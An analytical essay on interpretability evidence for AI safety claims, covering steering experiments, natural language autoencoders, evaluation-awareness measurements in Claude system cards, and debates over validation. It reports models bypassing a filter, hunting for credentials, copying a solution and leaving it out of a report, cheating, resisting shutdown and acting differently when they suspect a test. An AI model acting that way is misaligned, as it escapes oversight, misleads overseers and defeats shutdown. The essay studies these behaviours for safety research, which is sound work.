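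Steering with vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering with vectors for negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia, or for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. Because the steered and unsteered results agree, they are fairly good evidence that these vectors causally influence the model's behavior.

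It is much weaker support for the claim that the model was relaxed. Anthropic cautions that emotion vectors represent emotion concepts for any character in the text, including the user, and that they reflect the immediate context more than a lasting state. Anthropic suggests that negative emotion may have an effect on the model similar to the rumination it causes in people, but this explanation of the result is speculation. The vectors also don't provide a simple risk score. In other tests, a representation of desperation grew as the model repeatedly failed a task, then fell once it cheated, so negative emotion preceded this kind of misbehaviour even though it restrained another.

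The risk-related feature that Anthropic describes in most detail is labelled "unsafe and risky code". Anthropic tested it in a session in which the model lacked the credentials to submit a code change and searched the computer's memory for them. Suppressing the feature reduced the search, because the model no longer considered it and tried ordinary methods. Strengthening the feature also reduced the search, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. Some accounts of the card report that suppressing risk-related features made the model more aggressive, but the steering results for this feature do not show that.

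In other settings, a moderate increase in such features led to more misbehaviour and a large increase led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that these features carry both the idea of the forbidden action and a negative judgement of it, so a moderate increase brings up the idea of the action while a large one triggers the judgement. The mistaken account may come from confusing these results with the emotion experiment, or with a separate experiment on evaluation awareness, where suppression did lead to more misbehaviour.

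Both kinds of steering on the "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the search rate, so only the refusals showed that their effects differed. A developer monitoring this feature could not assume that a higher reading always meant more danger, because the highest readings were associated with refusal.

As further evidence of a negative judgement, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to this feature were all for negative, intense emotions. The top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature. That would be about eight times the typical value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so the similarity is probably not chance, but the feature and these vectors still point in very different directions.

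### Why an accurate reconstruction can come from a false description

Anthropic explained how it trains activation verbalizers a month after the card appeared. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a text of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only that text and produces an activation *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small, and the researchers report their success as

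fraction of variance explained = 1 − average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Both models start as copies of the model under study, and first learn from summaries of text that Claude wrote. This alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

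The reward depends only on the reconstruction, so it doesn't require the text to be true. Suppose every activation is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on whether a piece of code works. The verbalizer could write "the user is a doctor" for the first and "the user is a lawyer" for the second. A reconstructor that learned this mapping would rebuild every activation perfectly from false sentences. Similarly, in early experiments without the training on summaries, some texts became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

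Like PCA, the score also gives the most weight to whatever accounts for the most variance. If a model's suspicion that it was being tested accounted for 0.1% of the variance, the verbalizer could leave it out or describe it wrongly with almost no effect on the score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the reconstructor's accuracy only slightly, but should have ruined it if the reconstructor had relied on exact wording or order. Cutting the text to two or three sentences reduced accuracy a lot, as expected when information is missing. The descriptions therefore seem to convey information mostly through their ordinary meaning.

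The researchers tested whether the verbalizer invents claims by running it on ordinary text and having another model check each factual claim against that text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training even as the reconstruction improved. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. The chronicle's name still conveys the right subject, which helps explain how false text can be useful to the reconstructor.

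Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for testing individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend looking for repeated themes and confirming them by other means. For instance, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and its verbalizer's output had mentioned Russian well before the answer began. So the researchers looked for faulty training examples and found some that paired translated prompts with answers still in the original language.

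These checks apply to claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text, but a claim that the model suspects a test can't be checked this way. The researchers did validate one description of the model's situation by intervening. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, in a prompt that also revealed a reward for even numbers, and it almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model along the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, so the description captured something that could affect the model's choice.

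It is harder to draw conclusions from what an NLA's descriptions leave out. The researchers tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers. Descriptions from an NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned these flaws and helped automated investigators find the cause of the model's behaviour. Descriptions from NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the individual biases but did not mention the scoring system. A developer who had looked only at the later layer could have wrongly concluded that the model contained no information about the scoring system.

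### How often Claude suspected a test

The best-known figures in the Mythos Preview card come from the verbalizer. Anthropic had another AI system put the model through simulated scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, and removed those that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. The researchers then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns, and a grader looked for signs that the model thought it was being tested. Secondary accounts put the rate of unspoken awareness at either about 29% or 8% to 17%, and the figures differ because they measure different things.

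| What Anthropic counted | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Turns with clear signs | 7.6% |
| Turns with clear or ambiguous signs | 17.0% |
| Separate conversations, as the model experienced them | About 29% |
| Whole investigations, which can contain several conversations | More than half |
| Turns in ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic | About 0.3% |

A conversation counts if any of its turns does, so the rate is higher for conversations than for turns. If each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of counting, 27% of four-turn conversations and 33% of five-turn ones would count. The model openly mentioned its suspicion in some of the turns included in the 7.6%, but not in most. The high rate for whole investigations may partly reflect closing discussions in which the tester talked about the evaluation.

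The coding sessions are a useful control because they show that the method does not find evaluation awareness everywhere, but they were much less dramatic than the scenarios. In one scenario, a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace received a request for enriched uranium, and the verbalizer described a safety evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations with higher stakes might trigger such descriptions more often than coding sessions do.

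A second measurement gave limited support. The researchers built a probe direction from pairs of prompts in which one described the situation as a test and the other did not. They found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer. They presented four examples that both methods flagged. The agreement makes those examples more convincing but is only weak evidence about the overall rate.

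Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the meaning claim more systematically on Opus 4.6. They could not observe the model's beliefs, so they changed conditions that should affect those beliefs and checked whether the measurement moved in the expected direction. The measurement was generally higher on evaluations than on real use. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote test questions as realistic requests, the measurement fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences could be noise.

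The results support using the measurement to compare conditions, but not to estimate an absolute rate of awareness. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. Under that rule, a false alarm on one token in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. In a control set of 50 coding sessions, the only two sessions flagged were about designing evaluations. The measurement also missed some awareness in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, where it found less than the model expressed openly.

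The results of rewriting questions to be more realistic also have another possible explanation. The verbalizer may only be recognising the format, since a multiple-choice chemistry question looks like a benchmark whether or not the model draws any conclusion from that. The steering experiment helps address this possibility because it left the question unchanged.

### What suppressing evaluation awareness changed

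In the April card, Anthropic reports no obvious difference in the model's behaviour between scenarios that aroused a lot of suspicion and those that did not. It then tried to suppress the suspicion in an early version of Mythos Preview. It built one vector for recognising a test, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. It subtracted each vector at every layer, at about the greatest strength that still left the text normal. As a control, it used pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

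Suppressing the three vectors made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with users who wanted help with something harmful increased the most. Deception and cooperation with harmful system instructions rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The steered model still misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

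Because of the control vectors, this is reasonable evidence that the suppressed directions affect the model's behavior. It is less clear that those directions represent only a belief about being tested. A vector derived from prompts about monitoring might also represent general caution about harmful requests, so subtracting it could make the model more compliant even if its suspicions stayed the same. The small effects are even weaker evidence that the model would behave well if it were sure a situation was real, because that inference also assumes that the suppression removed most of the suspicion.

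Anthropic judged the 29% rate low enough for it to have, with its other evidence, a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in extreme cases. This judgment assumes that the verbalizer missed little awareness in the remaining 71%, which the blackmail result from Opus 4.6 gives reason to doubt. Anthropic's other evidence, particularly the model's behaviour in real internal use, does not depend on that assumption.

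### New checks in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, to selected partners. Their *System Card* (2026) describes broader monitoring than in April. Anthropic trained probes for concepts such as dishonesty, reward hacking and emotions, and ran them on every transcript for most of the later stages of training. A version of Claude then examined the worrying transcripts with an NLA and looked for places where the NLA's description of the activations conflicted with the model's stated reasoning.

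A probe can be useful even when its label is wrong. One labelled "feeling bored" led reviewers to a session in which the model copied a finished solution from a project's history and left this out of its report. This was a real problem, although copying a solution doesn't suggest boredom.

Anthropic is also more careful than it was in April about what these measurements mean. It warns that NLAs can hallucinate, and that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. But the card's summary still goes further, describing the model as aware that some of its actions were transgressive. In one example, the model said it was checking the network connection, then split a web address into pieces to get past a filter. The NLA described a trick to bypass the filter, but anyone who read the command could have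 given the same description.

Anthropic's explanation of why the model abandoned a thorough search after a single step is more doubtful. The NLA described a token budget that was about to run out, although 2.43 million tokens remained, and Anthropic suggests that this mistaken impression partly caused the early stop. The only evidence for this causal claim is the NLA's description. The researchers could test the claim by suppressing the impression and having the model continue.

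Anthropic did run such a test for grader awareness, but not on the final Mythos 5. It warns that the version tested differs in important ways, so results for the final model could be significantly different. In coding tasks where another model judged the work, the NLA often showed signs that the model expected a grader, and these became more common during training. Probes built from contrasting prompts gave matching results, but SAEs again did not detect it. Anthropic then subtracted grader-awareness vectors while the model worked, with the train sentences as a control. The model became less likely to advertise its own good conduct, point out minor decisions as judgement calls, or announce that it was following instructions. Its training reward also fell, though the overall content of its solutions changed little.

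This causal claim has better support than most in the two cards because the measurement, the behaviour and the reward all changed together. However, when Anthropic rewrote training prompts to resemble real use, the same habits became less common even though the NLA measured only a modest drop in grader awareness. So something else about the training prompts must also encourage the habits.

Anthropic compared three measurements of evaluation awareness on Mythos 5. The first combined three probe directions. The second was the share of 300 sampled tokens whose NLA descriptions mentioned a test. The third was the model's own estimate, when asked afterwards, of whether the conversation had been an evaluation. All three were high in the simulated scenarios, but they were only weakly correlated. Anthropic leaves open whether they capture different aspects of evaluation awareness or are poor measurements.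 If they capture different aspects, a single percentage for "evaluation awareness" combines things that developers should report separately.

The change of method also makes it hard to compare models. The April figures count turns and conversations using one token per turn, while the June measurement is the share of tokens within a transcript. Anthropic reports no evidence of a dramatic rise in evaluation awareness over earlier models, but readers cannot check this by comparing the June results with the 29% from April. They would need results from the same method on both models. Even then, each model may have its own verbalizer, which could account for part of any difference in the results.

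## The dispute over whether predictive success is enough

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release, the rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The team had built the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and knew little about how the model recognised tests.

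Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) uses this as its main example and holds that such partial knowledge is often enough. Other researchers want to know why a measurement works before they rely on it. Still others doubt that anyone will ever know this in much detail.

### Judging a measurement by what it achieves

In the essay, the Google DeepMind team explains why it stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now starts from a goal that would make advanced AI safer, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the team picks a proxy task on a current one, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in a model that already shows it. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first and keep whatever works.

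Much of the argument comes from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). During 2024 it measured progress by how well an SAE rebuilt activations from few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower error meant for any practical use. The team learned more by testing whether probes on SAE features would hold up better on new kinds of data, and found that they mostly didn't. It still values SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for.

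The team also wants researchers to validate findings in terms that don't depend on interpretability. It considers a feature's apparent link to evaluation awareness weaker evidence than a finding that steering with an evaluation vector increases blackmail. By this standard, the claims in Anthropic's system cards that rest only on feature labels are hypotheses.

Researchers sometimes investigate a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While solving a set of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. But another group, Palisade, found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation for Gemini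 did not fully apply to other models.

The Sonnet 4.5 result has a similar weakness. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the vector might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the 8%, though it thinks this is unlikely. It also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail. If auditors chose a vector because it produced more misbehaviour, they would be deciding the result in advance. To choose fairly, they need to know something about what each vector does inside the model.

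### Wanting to know why it works

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues for fuller understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test provides a little information, and the results can mislead when pieced together. Fuller understanding would be like a proper debugger, which reveals many wrong assumptions at once. This would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they may for a scheming model and an honest one. Gao also compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to a program that someone fixed by changing settings until the error went away, so nobody can tell what will bring it back.

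In *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, Gerard Boxo applies this concern to deception probes. Boxo argues that developers can use a probe without understanding the model, but that they need that understanding to show that the probe is valid.

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is more concerned about incentives. Working with a model's internals takes more work than prompting, but pragmatists judge both by the same metric. Projects therefore survive if they improve the metric, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. Google DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as in an exercise where some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it.

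The team also limits open-ended exploration to short periods, usually about two weeks. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be useful for. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but thinks that too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

The case for mechanism depends on there being an explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, understand and test.

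### Working at a higher level

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that AI reasoning consists of steps that people can grasp. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak connections produce behaviour that no single part explains. The weather is another such system, and meteorologists forecast it without following each molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, but an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte. If a kilobyte were enough to capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation will also leave out rare cases, where many safety failures occur.

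They also point to earlier interpretability work that held up poorly under further tests. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but those components explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

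Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which reads and edits patterns of activity across many neurons. They have used it themselves, for instance to make models more honest. They argue that because models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove whole layers, the overall organisation may matter more than individual parts. *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) had earlier suggested that coarse descriptions of a complex system could support robust predictions in new conditions, but only about a limited range of things.

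The record is a good reason to distrust confident stories about single neurons, but critics are too harsh when they call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists practical successes, including a 2013 method that led to a state-of-the-art image classifier. However, its examples are improvements in performance, not safety.

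Their argument about compression also applies to their own method, because a single honesty direction is an even shorter description than a circuit. One reader of the article objected that representation engineering assumes flat, linear geometry and might fail in the ambiguous situations where people most need it. The curved representations of ages and number distributions somewhat support this objection, but nobody has established how often such curvature matters for honesty or deception.

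### Whether skipping the mechanism saves work

Boxo does not object to using probes to detect jailbreaks, because a person can read the prompt and check whether the probe was right. Deception is more difficult because reliable labels are scarce. If researchers instruct a model to deceive, the probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than the deception, as Kumar's probe did.

Researchers can instead use a model organism, a model they deliberately train to have a bad trait, such as underperforming on tests. But they have to show that it underperforms for the intended reason, which may require studying its internals or collecting a lot of behavioural evidence. Model organisms may also write at a different length or in a different style from normal models, and a probe could respond to those differences rather than to the trait.

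Researchers also need to compare the suspect model with harmless ones, because a high score means little on its own. By the same formula as for random networks, they would need 99 harmless models to reach a *p*-value of 0.01, even if the suspect model outscored them all. They would also have to train the harmless models similarly enough to the suspect model for a fair comparison.

One commenter replied to Boxo that mechanistic work does not avoid this burden. An auditor who finds a suspicious mechanism still has to persuade colleagues that the model behaves badly, and behavioural evidence is easier for them to judge. The commenter added that some uses need much less validation. A developer could test a probe on model organisms, then use it to block a deployed model's riskiest actions or have the model try again. The developer could not check whether the probe worked in deployment. The commenter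 admits that this is scary, but expects it to reduce risk somewhat.

This is a good answer when a mistake does little harm. If the probe wrongly flags an action, the model may only have to try again. The answer does not help a developer who wants to treat a low score as proof of honesty. In that case, Boxo is right that the work has shifted to validating the probe.

Simple mechanistic explanations need validation too. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* (2026) argues that people should trust tools less as they become more complex, and reports that Anthropic's natural language autoencoders make things up 35% to 75% of the time. A commenter replied that whether someone can test a claim matters more than the tool's complexity. The commenter had examined a small transformer's circuits and concluded that it had learned to match parentheses, but a few test sentences showed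 that it was attending to the latest bracket without tracking nesting depth.

### Whether a proxy can stand in for an unseen failure

Google DeepMind warns that a method can do well on a proxy without achieving the goal. For instance, a lie detector that recognises only written plans to lie could do well on a benchmark. The team recommends looking for such cases and testing on other kinds of data. Where no good proxy exists, it usually recommends waiting. For example, future models may reason in vectors instead of words, but the team knows too little about them to study their deception productively.

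Waiting is safe only if warning signs appear before serious harm. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told interviewer Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that he expects to see problems coming. He thinks researchers can already work on the underlying challenges, such as overseeing superhuman systems, though he sees some risk when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over. Deception is a difficult case for this view because researchers would get no warning from a failure that a model successfully hid.

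Suppose a detector has caught all 20 kinds of deception that researchers have tried. If the next kind were drawn at random from the same population, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, would give a 1 in 22 chance of missing it. But a kind of deception that nobody has noticed may have gone unnoticed because current methods miss it, so the true chance could be much higher.

Knowledge of the mechanism would help if it showed that the unseen kind depends on the same internal process as the kinds researchers have tested. But it would also come from current models, and an account of a mechanism can look accurate and still fail in new conditions. For example, the simplified bracket-matching models agreed with the original model almost perfectly on familiar patterns but failed on more deeply nested ones.

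Gao would want stricter tests of such accounts, but he acknowledges that every method currently scores zero on the strictest ones. His group can explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, but only in models that it trained to be easier to interpret. No full mechanistic account of deception exists yet, so a developer cannot choose one over a probe.

One reply to Gao questions whether this research could ever give certain answers about a model, arguing that a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might overturn them. The commenter still wants the research to continue, partly because it may apply better to future systems.

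### Whether knowing the geometry repays its cost

Detailed geometry has so far done little to improve detection. Google improved its misuse probes by combining token scores in better ways and training on more varied data, without mapping how Gemini represents cyberattacks. Geometry has helped more with steering between distant points on a curve. Following the curve also improved predictions of which personas behave alike, but a linear correction accounted for more than a third of that gain.

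*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* questions whether people should demand mechanistic knowledge at all. Doctors prescribe lithium without a complete account of how it works, and employers give people high-stakes jobs without scanning their brains. The paper proposes a benchmark that compares methods of any kind by their predictions under four increasingly difficult conditions.

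In a pilot on Gemma-2-2B, a linear probe did no better than chance on data unlike its training data. Its Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, was 0.501, while behavioural features scored 0.104 (lower is better). This is one probe on a small model, so it shows that a probe can do much worse than behavioural evidence, but not how often that happens. The comparison with people is also least reassuring about deception, since a dishonest employee can have an excellent record.

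Geometry may be more valuable for predicting when a detector will fail. In the earlier example with two kinds of nuisance, someone who knew how the nuisance had changed could have predicted the failure and repaired the detector without new labels. This requires knowing how the data varies, which is much easier to learn than a full account of the model's computation.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. The assistant has to pass the information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. This ties the measurement to predictions that people can check. Like natural language autoencoders, this method does not guarantee that the descriptions are true.

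### Whether internal measurements can support what regulators ask

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examine 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53. They argue that these increasingly call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, which behavioural tests cannot establish. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. They accept behavioural evidence for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular capability. (They checked the original legal text for only four of the 21 instruments, so their account of what the others require is less certain.)

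The argument is strictly true only if the model hides its objective perfectly. If a model with a hidden objective revealed it in 1% of independent tests, the chance of seeing nothing in 500 tests would be about 0.7%, so a clean record would be strong evidence against such an objective. The same record would be no evidence if the model never revealed the objective. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the model can hide, which a clean record does not measure.

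Seth and Sankarapu propose adding internal evidence to the voluntary testing that some developers already allow before release. A developer would supply a linear probe, an activation-patching result and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would try to reproduce all three in a secure computing environment. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, a threshold based on Apollo's results with deception probes. The doubts about labels and about transfer to other kinds of lies apply to this threshold too.

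Their argument against behavioural tests also applies to internal measurements, since probes don't measure most directions in a model's activations. They do make an objective harder to hide, because the model has to keep it out of the probe readings as well as its behaviour, but finding no sign of a hidden objective doesn't prove that there isn't one.

The proposed pilot also leaves out the claims that the paper says most need internal evidence. It covers only properties that a verifier can decide on a set of test examples, such as whether the model refuses to help with bioweapons. A verifier cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective by checking test examples. The pilot could still show whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, which would be useful to know before any regulator relies on such evidence.

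Seth and Sankarapu cite the hidden-goal exercise as evidence that internal tools can find hidden objectives. In that exercise, teams with interpretability tools did better than a team without access to the training data. Google DeepMind also praises the exercise but points out that the data contained obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search. Better access clearly helped, but the comparison does not show how much measurements of activations contributed.

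Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their proposal might replace weak behavioural assurance with weak mechanistic assurance. They hope that agreement between three kinds of evidence will reduce this risk, and say that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has a more modest aim for internal tools. He told Wiblin in July 2025 that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, if other techniques fill the gaps. Such tools would be valuable for monitoring, but they could miss a hidden objective.

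### What would change each side's mind

In practice the sides overlap. Google DeepMind wants some researchers to continue reverse-engineering networks, Boxo supports probes for jailbreaks, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce mechanistic research without ending it. They disagree most about what to do when a measurement has worked on every case that could be checked but must now be applied to one that can't. Pragmatists will use it if the earlier cases were good proxies for the new one, while Gao and Boxo want a better explanation of why it should work again. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not expect a detailed explanation and would rely on higher-level patterns.

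Google DeepMind says it would welcome a complex mechanistic method that demonstrably worked on an important proxy task. The most persuasive result would be using a mechanistic account to correctly predict that a probe would fail despite passing all its proxy tests.

Boxo allows that extensive behavioural evaluation may turn out to be good enough. Developers could test this by finalising a probe in advance and then checking it against misbehaviour that investigators later confirm by other means, such as computer logs. If probes kept catching new kinds of deception in these checks, there would be less reason to insist on knowing the mechanism. However, the checks would not include misbehaviour that nobody discovered.

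Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field's record should determine how much attention it gets. A circuit found in a large model under one set of conditions would count against their view if it then predicted rare failures under another. They would also have less reason to prefer high-level measurements if honesty directions failed on rare cases as often as circuits do.

Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over the next two to three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without using internal evidence. They would also revise it if, in that period, their proposed measurements were no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

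## Validation requirements for each kind of safety claim

Before applying a measurement to cases that nobody can check, a developer can work out which tests the claim needs and run them. Several groups have proposed frameworks for this, which overlap considerably but differ in what they require a researcher to prove.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions at the lowest level concern whether two things occur together, those at the second whether changing one thing changes the other, and those at the third whether a particular outcome would have been different if something had been changed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use these levels in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* to work out which claims an interpretability result supports.

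Their running example is refusal. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse, researchers can conclude that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can conclude that the change has this effect on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the same change would stop a new jailbreak. A third-level question would be which change would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded.

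Joshi, Mueller and colleagues regard third-level claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for a single prompt. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without the change, whereas a doctor can't observe how a treated patient would have fared untreated. Deciding which other activations to hold fixed is harder, and the result may not apply to other prompts.

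Evidence at the right level can still fit several explanations. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can separate them. The paper compares this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

The team annotated 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often researchers overstate their results. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to assert more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how the annotators read verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, and the team blames the field's immature vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers for *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, and none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Neither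 did any of the 30 papers in a second audit. Lin and Liu want researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

Mechanistic Validity, an online project, grades claims that a particular component of a network carries out a particular computation. Its *Verdicts* page sets out five grades:

| Grade | Main evidence required |
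|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined concept, a testable prediction and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the component changes the behaviour more than removing random components of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The component is also sufficient, the effect is specific, and the result repeats |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree |
| Validated (within scope) | A complete account within stated limits, including a new numerical prediction that came true |

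A claim's grade depends on its weakest kind of evidence, so a strong intervention result cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. A claim can also be graded "disconfirmed", or "underdetermined" if several explanations fit the evidence equally well.

Under these rules, a probe without interventions or control tasks can be rated no higher than "proposed", however accurate it is. That rating is fair for the claim that a model uses a representation of deception. It doesn't count against a misuse filter like Google's, which does not depend on that claim.

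The project has graded 13 published claims itself. Two claims, both about toy models, reached the top grade, while probing results and SAE features were among the three at the bottom. The grading is not fully consistent. The *Verdicts* page lists two circuits, one for comparing years and one for suppressing copied words, as typical of the third grade, but the list of case studies puts both in the second. Until independent graders apply the rules to the same claims and agree, the grades are best treated as structured opinions.

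The "evidence profile" is a shorter and more informal proposal. It keeps separate records of how well a signal distinguishes cases, whether changing the signal changes the behaviour, and whether the signal's name is accurate. The third record is its main addition. Suppose a direction detects plans for cyberattacks, and suppressing it stops the model from making them. If the direction is also active during compiler optimisation and hacking competitions, both results still hold, but "long technical reasoning" would be a better name for it. The proposal has only a hypothetical example so far, and no standard test for whether a name is accurate.

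Barez and colleagues provide the most detailed scheme, with formulas for five things: how well importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, how stable the findings are, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Their priorities for probes include testing on different distributions, varying the random seed and training sample, intervening along the probe's direction, and searching for confounders.

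One of their formulas measures the specificity of an intervention:

specificity = size of the effect on the target behaviour / total size of the effects on the target and control behaviours.

Suppose removing a direction lowers a deception score by 0.3 and the scores for translation and maths by 0.1 each. Specificity is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the researchers had not tested maths, it would have been 0.75 for the same intervention, so the number means little without the list of behaviours tested. Barez and colleagues call the scheme a starting point. They acknowledge that other formulas may suit some cases better, that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, and that a full evaluation may be impractical for large studies.

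*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces a system that evaluates interpretability research by running it rather than only reading the write-up, and applies it to 30 research outputs from people and AI agents. Running the research can show that a result does not replicate, but even a result that replicates may support only a weaker claim than the one in the write-up.

These applications show that people can use the frameworks to find gaps in published work, but not that claims which pass are more likely to hold up later. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues leave tests of that kind to future work.

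### Which checks each claim needs

The table below applies these ideas to the five kinds of safety claim. A dagger marks an entry based on a published source. The other entries are inferences from the detector trials, intervention experiments and system cards.

| Check | Detection | Absence | Comparison | Cause | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null baseline | Useful | Useful | Needed for each model† | Needed: random edits of equal size† | Needed† |
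| Repeatability | Needed† | Needed† | Needed for each model† | Needed† | Needed† |
| Tests under distribution shift | Needed† | Needed, including forms absent from training | Needed, with the same inputs for each model | Needed, on new prompts† | Needed† |
| Interventions | Not needed† | Useful | Useful | Needed† | Needed if the claim is that the model uses the concept† |
| Rival interpretations | Not needed if people check the alarms | Needed: the tool may miss some forms | Needed: the scale may have changed† | Needed: the edit may do general damage† | Needed† |
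| Agreement between independent methods | Useful | Needed | Useful | Needed for the strongest claims† | Needed† |
| Accurate geometry | Only enough to separate the cases† | Less important than coverage | Same direction and scale† | The right subspace† | Only if the claim is about shape or amount |

Most of the daggers come from Mechanistic Validity. The requirement to test detectors on different distributions comes from Barez and colleagues, and the geometry requirement for detection and cause claims comes from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues. The absence column has only one dagger. The frameworks mostly concern positive claims, such as that a component does something, whereas safety teams often want to show that a model does not do something.

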